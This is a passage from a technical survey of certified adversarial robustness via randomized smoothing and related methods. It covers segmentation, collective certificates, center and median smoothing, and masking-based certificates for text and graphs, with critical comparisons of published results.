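Training on noise accounts for most of the lost accuracy, so one remedy is to remove the noise before the network sees the image. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) does this by placing a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to turn noise into pictures by removing it in steps, in front of an ordinary segmentation network. Each noisy copy passes through the diffusion model and then the segmentation network. The certificate still holds because the two together serve as the base classifier.

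The denoiser has to know how much noise to expect. In training, it learned to restore mixtures of the form

√β · image + √(1 − β) · noise,

where β is close to 1 at the first step and close to 0 at the last. Dividing the mixture by √β gives the image plus noise of variance (1 − β)/β. The method therefore finds the step at which (1 − β)/β equals σ², multiplies the noisy copy by √β, and runs the denoiser as if the copy came from that step. For σ = 0.5, this is the step where β = 0.8.

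Laousy and colleagues compared using the denoiser to estimate the clean image in a single step with using it to remove the noise gradually. The single-step method was better at every noise level. On Cityscapes with σ = 1, it gave 47% certified accuracy, compared with 29% for the gradual method, which needed 258 runs of the denoiser for each copy. The gradual method also invents content, as one would expect from an image generator. In one example, it removed a flower pot and a person reading from the picture and changed the shape of the furniture.

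*Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* reports an average accuracy gain of 21 points over SegCertify across three noise levels and two datasets, Cityscapes and Pascal-Context. But all the SegCertify scores in that average come from full scale, where it performs very badly once the noise exceeds the training level. The paper's comparison at smaller scales used a network trained without noise, which puts SegCertify at a disadvantage. Fischer and colleagues had already reported much better figures for a noise-trained network at smaller scales. On Cityscapes at a radius of 0.34, the best diffusion version reached 68%, compared with 86% for SegCertify at half scale. At a radius of 0.67 the diffusion version reached 47%, while SegCertify had reached 82% at the larger radius of 0.82, though with 500 noisy copies instead of 100. Even at 0.17, where SegCertify also works well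 at full scale, SegCertify reached 88% and the diffusion version 78%.

This may be partly because the denoiser accepts only images of 256 by 256 pixels, so the method has to shrink each Cityscapes photograph drastically and then enlarge it, which destroys detail.

On Pascal Context, the diffusion method did improve results at a radius of 0.17, where accuracy rose from 55% to 67% and mIoU from 0.22 to 0.48. At 0.34, it reached 54% accuracy, only slightly more than the 51% that SegCertify had reached at the larger radius of 0.42 with 300 copies. Much of the gain comes from a better segmentation network, a large vision transformer that labels 85% of pixels correctly on clean images. When Laousy and colleagues added the denoiser to the noise-trained HrNetV2 instead, accuracy at 0.17 fell from 55% to 47%. Denoising is mainly useful because it lets users certify a strong existing network without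 retraining it. It increased the time for a full-scale Cityscapes image from 93 to 131 seconds.

### A coarser label instead of none

AdaptiveCertify, a method by Anani and colleagues, tests broader labels at unstable pixels. It needs a label hierarchy, in which "bus" belongs to "vehicle" and "vehicle" to "dynamic obstacle".

The method uses the first batch of noisy copies, usually ten, to choose the level of the hierarchy for each pixel. It averages the network's class probabilities over these copies and takes the gap between the top two. A pixel with a large gap keeps its fine label, and one with a smaller gap moves to a coarser level. The cut-off for keeping the fine label is 0.25 on Cityscapes and 0.7 on COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes with 171 classes.

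The method then draws the second batch and replaces each vote with the label above it at the chosen level, so that votes for "car" and "truck" both count for "vehicle". It applies the same binomial test as SegCertify, with a Bonferroni correction. If the method tested "car" on the second batch and then "vehicle" when "car" failed, each pixel would have several chances of a false positive, and the correction would have to account for them.

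The broader label receives all the votes of the finer one and possibly more, so abstentions can only decrease. But plain accuracy would reward a model for calling everything an obstacle. Anani and colleagues therefore score each correct label by how much it narrows down the answer. If a label covers G of the C classes, it earns

1 − log G / log C.

Certified information gain is the average score over all pixels. A correct fine label, which names a single class, scores 1, and a label that covers every class scores 0. With the 19 classes of Cityscapes, a correct "human" label, which covers "person" and "rider", scores 0.76. Errors and abstentions score 0. If the model uses only fine labels, certified information gain equals certified accuracy.

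At a radius of 0.17, the results on 200 images from each collection were:

| Collection | Classes | Abstained: SegCertify | Abstained: AdaptiveCertify | Information gain: SegCertify | Information gain: AdaptiveCertify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 19 | 7% | 5% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| ACDC | 19 | 21% | 16% | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Pascal Context | 59 | 20% | 16% | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| COCO-Stuff | 171 | 20% | 13% | 0.58 | 0.60 |

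Abstentions drop substantially, but the increase in information is small. That increase may also be slightly overstated, because Anani and colleagues chose the cut-offs that gave the highest information gain on the first 100 test images, half of the images in these results.

The value of a coarse label depends on its use. For a car, it may be enough to label a patch of ground as drivable or not. But on Cityscapes, one of the most common confusions among unstable pixels was between "building" and "person", and the most specific label in the hierarchy that covers both is "obstacle", which leaves out a distinction a driver would want.

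### Certified explanations

The same abstention rule works for any output that assigns a category to each pixel. In a 2025 paper, Anani and colleagues applied it to attribution maps, which score each pixel by how much it influenced a classifier's decision. Tiny changes to an image can alter these maps completely without changing the classifier's answer.

Labeling the top K% of the map's pixels as important and the rest as unimportant turns the map into a two-class segmentation. SegCertify then certifies the pixels that fall in the same class in nearly all of 100 noisy copies.

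One study tested 12 attribution methods on five image classifiers, mostly at a radius of 0.10. In attribution maps computed for individual input pixels, most gradient-based methods had almost no certifiable pixels. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the classifier's output changes, had the most, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the output back through the network.

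A stable map can still be useless. On one classifier, when Anani and colleagues computed the maps at the network's last spatial layer, two gradient methods had the highest certification rates because they produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image. To detect such cases, the researchers joined four images of different classes into one picture and measured how many of the certified important pixels lay in the quadrant with the right class. The two gradient methods did no better than chance, while RISE and LRP did well. RISE and LRP also did well in a deletion test, where the classifier's confidence fell steeply when the researchers removed the pixels certified as important.

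### Methods without smoothing

Other methods certify the network itself instead of a smoothed version of it.

*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) uses conformal inference, a statistical technique that predicts the range of new observations from a sample of earlier ones. In the Cityscapes experiment, the method draws 921 randomly altered copies of the image from within a given radius and runs the ordinary network on each. From these runs it computes an interval for each class score at each pixel. A pixel counts as robust if the interval for its usual label lies entirely above all the others. With 99.7% confidence, at least 99% of further copies drawn in the same way will leave every robust pixel's label unchanged.

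The method left 0.06% of pixels undecided at a radius of 0.17, compared with 7% for SegCertify and 5% for AdaptiveCertify, and took 210 seconds per image. At a radius of 0.82, the shares were 0.08%, 39% and 28%. The guarantees differ too much to rank the methods by these figures. The conformal guarantee covers alterations drawn at random from a uniform distribution. A random change of size 0.17 alters a typical value by about 0.02 of a brightness level in no particular direction, which barely affects a neural network's output. An attacker looks for the rare direction that changes the labels. The conformal guarantee can fail for up to 1% of alterations, and an attacker needs to find only one of them. It suits random disturbances that resemble the assumed distribution, but gives no protection against a deliberate attack.

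Massena and colleagues give a guarantee against the worst case. They build a segmentation network with a known Lipschitz constant L, so a change of size ε to the image moves the network's scores by at most Lε in Euclidean distance. If a pixel's top score leads the next by a margin M, the smallest change in scores that closes the gap lowers the top score by M/2 and raises the other by M/2. That change has size M/√2, so the pixel's label stays the same for any change to the image smaller than M/(√2L).

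An attacker has a single budget, ε, for changes across all the pixels. Each pixel has its own scores, so the squares of the changes add up. To alter a set of labels, the attacker needs ε² to be at least the sum of the squares of those pixels' radii. The method sorts the pixels by radius and counts how many labels the attacker could alter, starting with the smallest radius. If every pixel had a radius of 0.01, an attacker with a budget of 0.1 could alter at most 100 labels. This gives a lower limit on how many pixels stay correct in any one attack, but does not identify those pixels. Unlike smoothing, the method involves no sampling and no chance of error.

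Massena and colleagues compared the two methods on Cityscapes images of 1024 by 1024 pixels, counting abstentions as errors:

| Radius | Method | Runs of the network | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lipschitz | 1 | 81.8% | 0.1 s |
| 0.10 | SegCertify | 60 | 53.5% | 59.8 s |
| 0.10 | SegCertify | 80 | 83.1% | 62.1 s |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz | 1 | 77.3% | 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 38.9% | 60.3 s |
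| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 84.8% | 63.3 s |

They describe their method as about 600 times faster with comparable certificates. The certificates are comparable at a radius of 0.10, but at 0.17 SegCertify leads by 7.5 points. The rows with 60 runs are unfavourable to smoothing because 60 is close to the minimum number of copies for an image of this size, so SegCertify needs more noise to certify anything at a radius of 0.17.

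The speed advantage also depends heavily on how the program computes the statistics. Doubling the runs from 60 to 120 added only three seconds, so most of the minute must be spent on something other than running the network, presumably computing the p-values. With a lookup table for these, the Lipschitz method would probably be closer to a hundred times faster than SegCertify. It would still be fast enough for live video, unlike SegCertify.

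The main disadvantage is that the user has to train a special network. Massena and colleagues constrained every layer of a convolutional design and excluded transformers, because standard attention layers have no Lipschitz constant. To test the effect of this constraint, they ran SegCertify on one of their constrained networks, using small photographs of pets. SegCertify needed more than 1,000 noisy copies to certify more pixels than the Lipschitz calculation did. This suggests that SegCertify does better on Cityscapes mainly because it can use a more accurate network.

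Massena and colleagues also certified a network that marks polyps in images from inside the bowel. It runs in about 0.05 seconds, fast enough to assist a surgeon during a procedure. At a radius of 0.1, however, the certificate guarantees only that the network will miss at most 61% of the polyp pixels under attack.

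## Can the outputs be certified together instead of one by one?

SegCertify guarantees nothing about attacks larger than its certified radius. An attacker who can change any individual label may still be unable to change all of them at once, because every change must come from the same altered image. Certifying the outputs together can establish a minimum number of labels that the attack cannot change. Other methods treat the output as one object, such as a rectangle around a face, and bound how far an attacker can move it.

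### One altered image for every pixel

Suppose each pixel n has its own certified radius Rₙ and the attacker's budget is ε. A simple way to certify the whole image is to count the pixels whose radius exceeds ε. This count is valid but pessimistic, since it lets the attacker use a different altered image against each pixel.

A collective certificate is a number K such that, for every image x′ within ε of x, at least K of the predictions are the same at x′ as at x. The attacker now has to choose one x′ for all the pixels.

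Suppose an image has two halves of 100 pixels each, and a model labels each half without looking at the other. With noise of σ = 0.25, every label gets 90% of the vote, so every pixel has a radius of 0.32. Against an attack budget of 0.4, the simple count certifies no pixels. But to change labels in both halves, the attacker has to make a change of at least 0.32 in each, for a combined size of at least √(0.32² + 0.32²) = 0.45. This exceeds the budget, so the attacker can change labels in only one half and at least 100 labels survive, although the certificate does not identify which half they are in.

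Improving on the one-by-one certificates requires knowing which parts of the input each output depends on, as well as the certified radii. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* points out that any image at distance ε from the original lies outside every certified ball with a radius smaller than ε, so none of those certificates covers it.

### Graph networks with limited reach

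*Collective Robustness Certificates* (Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2023; first presented in 2021) applied this idea to graph neural networks, which label the nodes of a network, such as scientific papers in a citation network. A two-layer model labels each node using only nodes up to two links away, so changes elsewhere cannot affect that label.

Schuchardt and colleagues start with an ordinary certificate for each node n, which gives the smallest number kₙ of nearby changes that might alter its label. The attacker can make r changes in total, anywhere in the graph. Node n counts as lost only if at least kₙ of them are close enough to affect it. An optimization program finds the placement that loses the most nodes, and the number of remaining nodes is the collective certificate. Solving this exactly takes too long on large graphs, so they allow nodes to be partly lost and changes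 to be fractional. The problem then becomes a linear program, which can be solved quickly. This relaxation can lower the certified count but never raise it.

On Citeseer, a citation network with 2,110 nodes, the average certified budget rose from 7 deleted node attributes to 352, and each certificate took about 0.3 seconds. The average weights each budget by the share of nodes certified at that budget. The budget of 352 deletions applies to the whole graph, about one for every six nodes, and no individual node is more robust than before.

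If every output depends on the whole input, the method gives the same result as the simple count. It also doesn't help when the attacker can add links, because a new link can bring any node within reach of any other.

*Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who adds new nodes to a graph. When the added nodes equaled 5% of the graph, the paper's collective method certified 81.2% of Citeseer nodes, while certifying each node separately gave no certificates. The same reasoning applies to tampering with training data, because the attacker must choose one altered training set for all the test cases. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) uses it for false training labels, and *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) uses it for poisoning of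 the few examples a model learns from.

### Localized randomized smoothing

Most segmentation networks can use the entire image to label any pixel, so they have no strict limit on reach. Many still rely mainly on what is nearby. Localized randomized smoothing takes advantage of this by adding little noise near the pixels it is labelling and more noise further away:

1. Divide the image into a grid of cells.
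2. For each cell, draw a separate batch of noisy copies of the whole image. The noise has standard deviation σ_min in that cell and grows with distance from it, towards a chosen σ_max.
3. Run the base classifier on each copy, keep only the labels inside the cell, and take a vote at each pixel.
4. Compute a certificate for each pixel.
5. Combine the certificates in a linear program.

Let σₙ,d be the noise on input value d when the model labels pixel n, and let pₙ be the share of votes for the top label. The label stays the same for any change δ that satisfies

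Σ_d δ_d² / σₙ,d² < (Φ⁻¹(pₙ))².

This follows from the ordinary Gaussian result, because dividing each input value by its noise level makes the noise equal in all directions, and the formula of Cohen and colleagues then applies. With the same σ everywhere, the condition reduces to ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pₙ). With unequal noise, the certified neighbourhood is an ellipsoid that extends furthest in the directions with the most noise. Since distant parts of the image get more noise, a pixel's prediction is certified against larger changes there than nearby.

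In the two-halves example, suppose the model can now use the whole image for every label. The noise is 0.25 in the half being labelled and 1 in the other, and every label again gets 90% of the vote. Let a and b be the sums of the squared changes in the left and right halves. The left labels are certified while 16a + b < 1.64, and the right labels while a + 16b < 1.64. Breaking one half's certificates still takes an attack of size 0.32. Breaking both means violating both conditions. Adding them gives 17(a + b) ≥ 3.28, so the attack must have size at least 0.44. This is slightly less than the 0.45 for fully separate halves, because each change now also slightly affects the other half's labels.

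For a real image, the program is:

minimize Σₙ tₙ
subject to Σ_d b_d / σₙ,d² ≥ (1 − tₙ)(Φ⁻¹(pₙ))² for every pixel n,
and Σ_d b_d ≤ ε².

Here b_d ≥ 0 is the squared change to input value d, and tₙ is 1 if the label at pixel n survives and 0 if it may change. The program can set tₙ to 0 only by using enough of the budget to move the input outside that pixel's certified neighbourhood. Every possible attack corresponds to some choice of the b_d, so no attack can leave fewer labels intact than the minimum. The sum can cover any chosen set of pixels, so a user can find, for example, at least how many of the pixels labelled "pedestrian" must keep that label.

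Sharing variables between pixels makes the program much smaller. All the input values in a cell have the same noise, so one b per cell is enough. If the method rounds vote shares down to a fixed set of levels, pixels in the same cell and at the same level can also share a variable. For Cityscapes images at half scale, 24 cells and 2,048 levels give about 49,000 variables instead of more than two million. As with the graph certificate, allowing fractional values of tₙ speeds up the calculation and can only lower the result.

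### Results and cost of localized smoothing

The linear program gives the user some guarantee against much larger attacks. In one experiment on Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs with labelled objects, counting the pixels separately gave no guarantee beyond an attack size of 0.45. This is about the radius that a unanimous vote certifies with the number of copies used. Combining the same certificates in the linear program raised the limit to 1.15, although fewer labels survive as the attack grows.

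It is less clear whether localized smoothing beats ordinary smoothing. The Pascal VOC experiment used a U-Net, a common segmentation network, and a grid of 15 cells. With 10,240 noisy copies for each pixel's vote, localized smoothing did better than a version of SegCertify that counts certified pixels, when the model's mIoU was above 0.35. In one comparison, it raised mIoU from 0.46 to 0.52 and the average certified radius from 0.24 to 0.25. But each cell needed its own batch, so localized smoothing used 153,600 copies in total, 15 times as many as SegCertify. When SegCertify was also given 153,600 copies, it did better over most of the range.

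On Cityscapes, localized smoothing gave stronger certificates than SegCertify only for models with an mIoU of 0.21 or less, which are too inaccurate to be useful, even though it used 24 times as many copies. The paper offers three possible explanations, which the experiment cannot separate: the networks were not trained on localized noise, the grid may not match how the network uses the image, and the network, DeepLabv3, is designed to take in a wide area around each pixel.

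Massena and colleagues left the method out of their speed comparison, citing 153,600 noisy copies and 1,204 seconds per Cityscapes image. Running the network took almost all of that time, since each linear program took under 3 seconds. The number of copies was a choice, and SegCertify used the same number in that experiment. But the method cannot avoid running a separate batch for each cell, so a grid of 24 cells needs 24 times as many runs to estimate each vote equally well.

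The method works better on graphs. It was tested on Citeseer with APPNP, a model that can use the whole graph but gives more weight to closely connected nodes. Against attackers who delete node attributes, localized smoothing reached up to three times the average certified radius of ordinary smoothing, and its most accurate model beat ordinary smoothing's by about 7 percentage points. Part of the gain in radius came from a new certificate for individual nodes, which uses the variance of the model's scores and beat the older certificate even when the noise was the same everywhere. The accuracy gap remained when both methods used the new certificate. The gains were smaller against attackers who add attributes, and with a six-layer graph network, some models with ordinary smoothing were certified against more additions.

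### Limiting how far an output can move

Some outputs have no separate labels to count. For these, *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) bounds how far an attack can move the output. The user chooses the distance function d, which must be symmetric and satisfy the triangle inequality, meaning that going from one output to another through a third is never shorter than going directly.

The smoothed output f̄(x) is the centre of the smallest ball, measured in d, that contains at least half of the base model's outputs on noisy copies of x. Let R be the radius of a ball around f̄(x) that would still contain more than half of the outputs after any change to the input of size up to ε. Then

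d(f̄(x), f̄(x′)) ≤ 2R for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

At x′, the ball of radius R around f̄(x) contains more than half of the outputs, and the smallest ball around f̄(x′) contains at least half, so the two balls share at least one output. The smallest ball has radius at most R, because otherwise the ball around f̄(x) would be smaller. The distances from the shared output to the two centres therefore add up to at most 2R.

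The method finds R using the worst-case formula for a shifted Gaussian. A ball that contains slightly more than a fraction Φ(ε/σ) of the outputs at x will still contain more than half of those at x′. For ε = σ, this fraction is 84%.

Finding the smallest ball exactly can be very slow, so the practical version picks the sampled output with the lowest median distance to the others. The ball around it may be up to twice as large as necessary, which weakens the guarantee from 2R to 3R. The method also has to allow for sampling error, so with the 10,000 copies used in the face experiment, it cannot certify attacks larger than about 2σ.

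Kumar and Goldstein tested the method on a face detector. With ε = 2σ and attacks of size up to 0.5, the median certificate over 50 images guaranteed that the rectangles before and after the attack would overlap by at least 80% (intersection over union). Across their experiments, certifying one example took one to three minutes.

Center smoothing can also certify a segmentation, with the number of changed labels as the distance. It certifies the whole label map at once, so it doesn't have to correct for millions of tests, an advantage Kumar and Goldstein emphasize. But the factor of three weakens the guarantee. If the ball has a radius of 2% of the pixels, the certificate only guarantees that an attacker can change up to 6%. It also doesn't identify which pixels may change, so a benchmark has to assume that the attacker changes the correct labels first. In a test on Pascal VOC with a network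 that labelled each quarter of the image separately, SegCertify and localized smoothing both did better than center smoothing.

### Medians for numbers and boxes

If the output is a single number, its median over the noisy copies is a natural smoothed output. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, proved a guarantee for it. Let h_q(x) be the value below which a share q of the base model's outputs fall. For every change δ smaller than ε,

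h_Φ(−ε/σ)(x) ≤ h_½(x + δ) ≤ h_Φ(ε/σ)(x).

The proof replaces the number with yes-or-no questions of the form "is the output at most y?" Because each question has only two answers, the Gaussian formula limits how much the probability of "yes" can change for any value y.

Chiang and colleagues used σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, for which the two limits are roughly the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. If these are 6 pixels apart, no attack within ε can move the median outside that range. The standard guarantee for the mean is much weaker, because it depends on the full range of possible outputs. For a coordinate between 0 and 640 with a mean of 320, it guarantees only that the mean stays between 48 and 592, even if nearly all the noisy copies agree.

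An object detector complicates this because it returns a list of boxes whose length and order can change from one noisy copy to the next. Chiang and colleagues group the boxes by label and location and sort them by position, so that the same place in the list usually holds the same object. They fill the gaps left by missing boxes with infinity. They bound each box's four coordinates separately and check the 16 combinations of extreme values for the one that overlaps least with the true box. Bounding the coordinates separately brings back the problem that collective certificates address, because it assumes the attacker can use the whole budget on each coordinate, even if no single perturbation could cause the worst changes to two coordinates at once.

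They tested the method on 5,000 photographs from COCO with the detector YOLOv3 and 2,000 noisy copies per image. Average precision, a score that penalizes both missed and false detections, fell from 49% without smoothing to 32% with it. The certified score was only 4.2%, or 0.4% if the noise was not removed before running the detector. An attack they ran reduced the share of objects found by just 1.1%, so the certificate may be very conservative, though a stronger attack might have done more damage. Such methods also take a lot of computation, and *LipSSD* (2026) notes that they are hard to use where detection has to be fast. It instead tries to make detectors more robust without a certificate.

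Recent papers on numerical outputs measure the change in output from different reference points. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) lets the user set a tolerance and looks for the largest radius within which the smoothed output stays that close to its prediction on the clean input. *TrajRS* (2026), which certifies predictions of where pedestrians will walk, measures distance from the true path, so its certificate is useful for testing on recorded data but could not be computed by a car on the road.

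Averages and medians can also mislead when there are several plausible answers. Another car at a junction may turn at once or wait, and the average of those two predictions is a path that no driver would take. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) groups the noisy predictions into clusters and smooths each cluster separately. The smoothed model then picks a cluster at random, with probability proportional to its size. For every input within a given radius, the method guarantees a minimum probability that the result falls within a stated set of regions, such as one around each plausible path. In a simulated drone-control task, it had 90% fewer collisions than the best earlier smoothing method, though this measures the smoothed controller's performance, not the guarantee.

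### Choosing between the guarantees

| Method | What is guaranteed | Perturbation | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegCertify | The majority label of every labelled pixel stays the same | ℓ2 change smaller than σΦ⁻¹(τ) | Separately for each pixel |
| Localized smoothing | At least K of the chosen labels stay the same | ℓ2 change up to a chosen ε; a version for graphs covers changed attributes | Separately for each label; abstentions count as lost |
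| Center smoothing | The output moves by at most 3R in a chosen distance | ℓ2 change up to a chosen ε | The whole output or nothing |
| Median smoothing | Each number stays between two known percentiles | ℓ2 change smaller than a chosen ε | None, but the range may be too wide to be useful |

SegCertify gives the most useful guarantee about labels for attacks smaller than its radius, because the user knows exactly which labels are safe. Localized smoothing is stronger for larger attacks if the model relies mostly on nearby input and the user has enough compute for the extra copies. With a one-cell grid, localized smoothing reduces to ordinary smoothing with a separate radius for each pixel.

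Median smoothing gives a much tighter bound than center smoothing for a single number. If the noisy outputs are normally distributed with standard deviation s, then for ε = σ the median can move by at most s, while the bound from the practical version of center smoothing is about 4.5s. Center smoothing is more useful for outputs such as generated images, where bounding each number separately would do little to establish whether two pictures look alike.

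## Why do text, graphs and files need a different kind of noise?

Gaussian noise suits photographs because a slightly different pixel value gives a slightly different colour. Bytes, words and links have no such scale. On an ordinary PC processor, byte 116 can mean "jump if equal" and byte 117 "jump if not equal". The numbers a language model assigns to words have little to do with what the words mean, and a link between two nodes of a graph either exists or doesn't.

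An attacker cannot change text, a graph or a file by a tiny amount, but a few whole changes may be enough to mislead a model. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) notes that adding or removing a few links can make a graph neural network less accurate than a model that ignores the links altogether. Most earlier attacks treated each link as a number between 0 and 1 and followed the gradient, which can point the wrong way when a link can only be added or removed. Searching over whole links reduced accuracy by about 11% more than the best of those attacks.

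A certificate for text, graphs or files has to count changes, using Hamming distance or an edit distance. The smoothing mechanism also has to produce valid inputs, or at least inputs the base classifier can learn to classify.

### The general recipe

Smoothing works with any noise that makes the random copies of nearby inputs overlap heavily. To measure the overlap, take an original input x and a changed input x′, and let Δ be the most by which the probability of any set of copies can differ between the two. The copies to which the base classifier gives a particular label form one such set, so the label's share of the vote also changes by at most Δ. If the top label has a share p at x, it keeps its majority at x′ whenever

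p − Δ > 1/2.

The copies must also contain enough information to be classified, but the mechanism does not have to imitate the attack. *RS-Del* (Huang et al.) calls the belief that it must a misconception, and points out that matching the mechanism exactly to the attack is not the best choice for some attacks on images.

### Hiding most of the input

The simplest mechanism of this kind hides a random part of the input. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, keep k of an image's d pixels, picked at random, and replace the others with a symbol that means "no information". Suppose an attacker changes r pixels. If a copy hides all of them, it is the same copy that the original image would have given. The vote can change only through copies that leave at least one changed pixel visible, and the share of such copies is

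Δ = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k),

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels out of d.

Images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels. If each copy keeps 45 of them and the attacker changes 8, then Δ is about 0.38, so the certificate requires a vote of 88%. Levine and Feizi's smoothed classifier, keeping 45 pixels, labelled 96.7% of the test digits correctly, and they certified more than half of all test digits against any change to 8 pixels. Their attack had to change a median of 31 pixels, compared with 9 for an ordinary network. Keeping 100 pixels raised accuracy to 98.8% but halved the median certificate to 4 pixels.

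On ImageNet, keeping 1,000 of 50,176 pixels gave 61% accuracy and a median certificate of 16 pixels. The same network without smoothing can reach 76%. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) extends ablation to guarantee that a label stays among the model's top k predictions.

For text, the mechanism can hide each word independently with probability m. It hides all r changed words with probability mʳ, so the certificate holds when

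p − (1 − mʳ) > 1/2.

With m = 0.9 and a vote of 95%, this covers any five changed words. Even a unanimous vote covers only six, because seven changed words would leave at least one visible in more than half of the copies. *RobustMask* (2025) applies the same reasoning to text-ranking models, which attackers try to manipulate by changing words in a document.

RanMASK, the best-known version for text classification, hides a fixed share of the words. *MaskPure* (2024) lists its results on AG News, a collection of short news items:

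| Share of words hidden | Accuracy | Reported median certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 word |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 words |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 words |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 words |

The first two certificates cannot be guarantees of the kind derived above. If the mechanism hides 40% of the words, a changed word is visible in 60% of the copies, which is enough to decide the majority. If it hides 60%, it hides both of two changed words in only about 36% of the copies, so at least one is visible in the other 64%. The figure for 90% is possible, but it probably also depends on an approximation. *MaskPure*, following RanMASK, assumes that the copies showing a changed word received the top label before the change at the same rate as all copies. That estimate is too low if the label depends on a few words, which are the ones an attacker would change. The strict bound assumes that every copy showing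 a changed word had received the top label.

### Sorting the random copies

The rule p − Δ > 1/2 is exact for masking, but for other mechanisms it can miss most of the robustness that could be certified. In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) replace values instead of masking them. They keep each value with a fixed probability and otherwise swap it for a different one chosen at random.

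Suppose the input consists of zeros and ones, the mechanism keeps each with probability 0.8, and the attacker has changed two of them. The other positions behave identically for x and x′, so they can be ignored. The copies fall into three groups:

| Values at the two changed positions | Probability from x | Probability from x′ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both as in x | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 |
| One as in x, one as in x′ | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 |
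| Both as in x′ | 0.04 | 0.64 | 1/16 |

We know only that the base classifier gives the top label to a share p of the copies from x. To minimize the top label's probability at x′, the worst base classifier assigns that label to the groups in order of their ratios, from the highest down, until the share reaches p. This is the discrete form of the Neyman–Pearson argument behind the Gaussian radius, where the same ordering produced a half-space.

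If p = 0.98, the worst classifier gives the label to all of the first two groups, which uses up 0.96, and to half of the last. The label's share at x′ is then 0.04 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.68, still a majority. If p = 0.9, the label covers the first group and only part of the middle one, and its share at x′ is only 0.30. The label is guaranteed a majority at x′ only when p is above about 0.97. The simpler rule would certify nothing here, since Δ is 0.6.

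Lee and colleagues used this method to certify black-and-white digits. For the same smoothed model, sorting the copies gave an average certificate of 3.5 pixels, compared with 1.8 from the Gaussian formula. One can use the Gaussian formula after adding Gaussian noise to the zeros and ones and rounding the result, but it does not account for the rounding.

Lee and colleagues also checked every possible change to one or two pixels. The certificate guaranteed 92.1% accuracy against one changed pixel, where the true accuracy was 95.4%, and 77.4% against two, where it was 92.6%. The guarantees are lower than the true figures because the certificate must hold for any base classifier with the same vote. For decision trees that use each input feature at most once, the researchers could compute the worst case exactly.

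For images as large as ImageNet's, the calculation took about four days for each noise level and radius, because the probabilities are so small that the program has to work with exact whole numbers. The results apply to any model and any image of that size, so each calculation has to be done only once.

Masking certified more in practice than random replacement. The median certificate on digits was 8 pixels with masking and 4 with replacement. On ImageNet, it was 16 whole pixels with masking and a single colour value of one pixel with replacement. Levine and Feizi attribute this to the information left in each copy. Masking marks which pixels are genuine, while random replacement leaves the network to classify the image without that information. They calculated that a masked ImageNet copy holds more than twice as much information about the original as a replaced copy with the same requirement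 on the vote.

Masking does better than random replacement when it makes the base classifier right more often. The certificate itself gives masking no advantage. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) proved in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* that random replacement certifies at least as much as masking for the same vote and rate of change, and that the difference disappears as the vocabulary grows.

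### Graphs with few links

Most pairs of nodes in a real graph have no link, so flipping zeros (absent links) and ones (links) with the same probability is a poor choice. A graph with 2,000 nodes and 4,000 links has about two million possible links. Flipping each entry with probability 1% removes about 40 links and adds about 20,000, so most links in the resulting graph are noise.

*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) introduced sparsity-aware noise, which adds and removes links at different rates. If it adds each missing link with probability 0.001 and removes each existing one with probability 0.6, a typical copy keeps about 1,600 of the original links and gains about 2,000 false ones. The noise is still heavy, but the network can learn to handle it.

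With two rates, the certificate has separate budgets for links the attacker adds and links the attacker removes. Suppose the top label has 90% of the vote. If an attacker removes r links, the worst base classifier places its 10% of wrong votes on copies that contain none of them. Each such copy is (0.999/0.6)ʳ times as likely after the attack, so for up to four removals the label's share can fall to

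1 − 0.1 × (0.999/0.6)ʳ.

The share can fall to 54% after three removals and 23% after four, so the certificate covers three. If the attacker adds one link, the share can fall to 0.9 × 0.6/0.999, which is also about 54%, and a second addition could bring it below half. The certificate covers more removals than additions because the noise itself removes so many links.

The calculation is also much faster than the one Lee and colleagues used on ImageNet. With a additions and b removals, their contributions to the likelihood ratio partly cancel, so the ratio depends only on how many of the a + b affected links are the same in the copy as in x′. It can take only a + b + 1 different values, however large the graph is.

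The two budgets also give a certificate for graph edit distance, which is the lowest total cost of the edits that turn one graph into another. The user sets the cost of each kind of edit. If adding a link costs 3 and removing one costs 1, the certificate in the example covers every graph within a total cost of 3. Graph edit distance does not depend on how the nodes are numbered, so the certificate also requires a model whose answers do not depend on the numbering. Standard graph neural networks meet this requirement.

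Some attackers control a few nodes but can change only some of each node's attributes. Hiding whole nodes removes more information than is needed to defend against this attack, and adding noise to every node disturbs many that the attacker cannot reach. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) picks a random subset of nodes and adds noise only to those. The ordinary certificate for the noise applies when the subset includes every node the attacker changed; otherwise the certificate must allow for the worst case, as with masking. The same method works for images in which an attacker changes a few pixels by a limited amount.

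### Sets of points

Three-dimensional scanners produce point clouds, which are unordered sets of points. An attacker may move, add or remove points. Gaussian noise on the coordinates can certify robustness only to moved points, because adding or removing points changes the number of coordinates.

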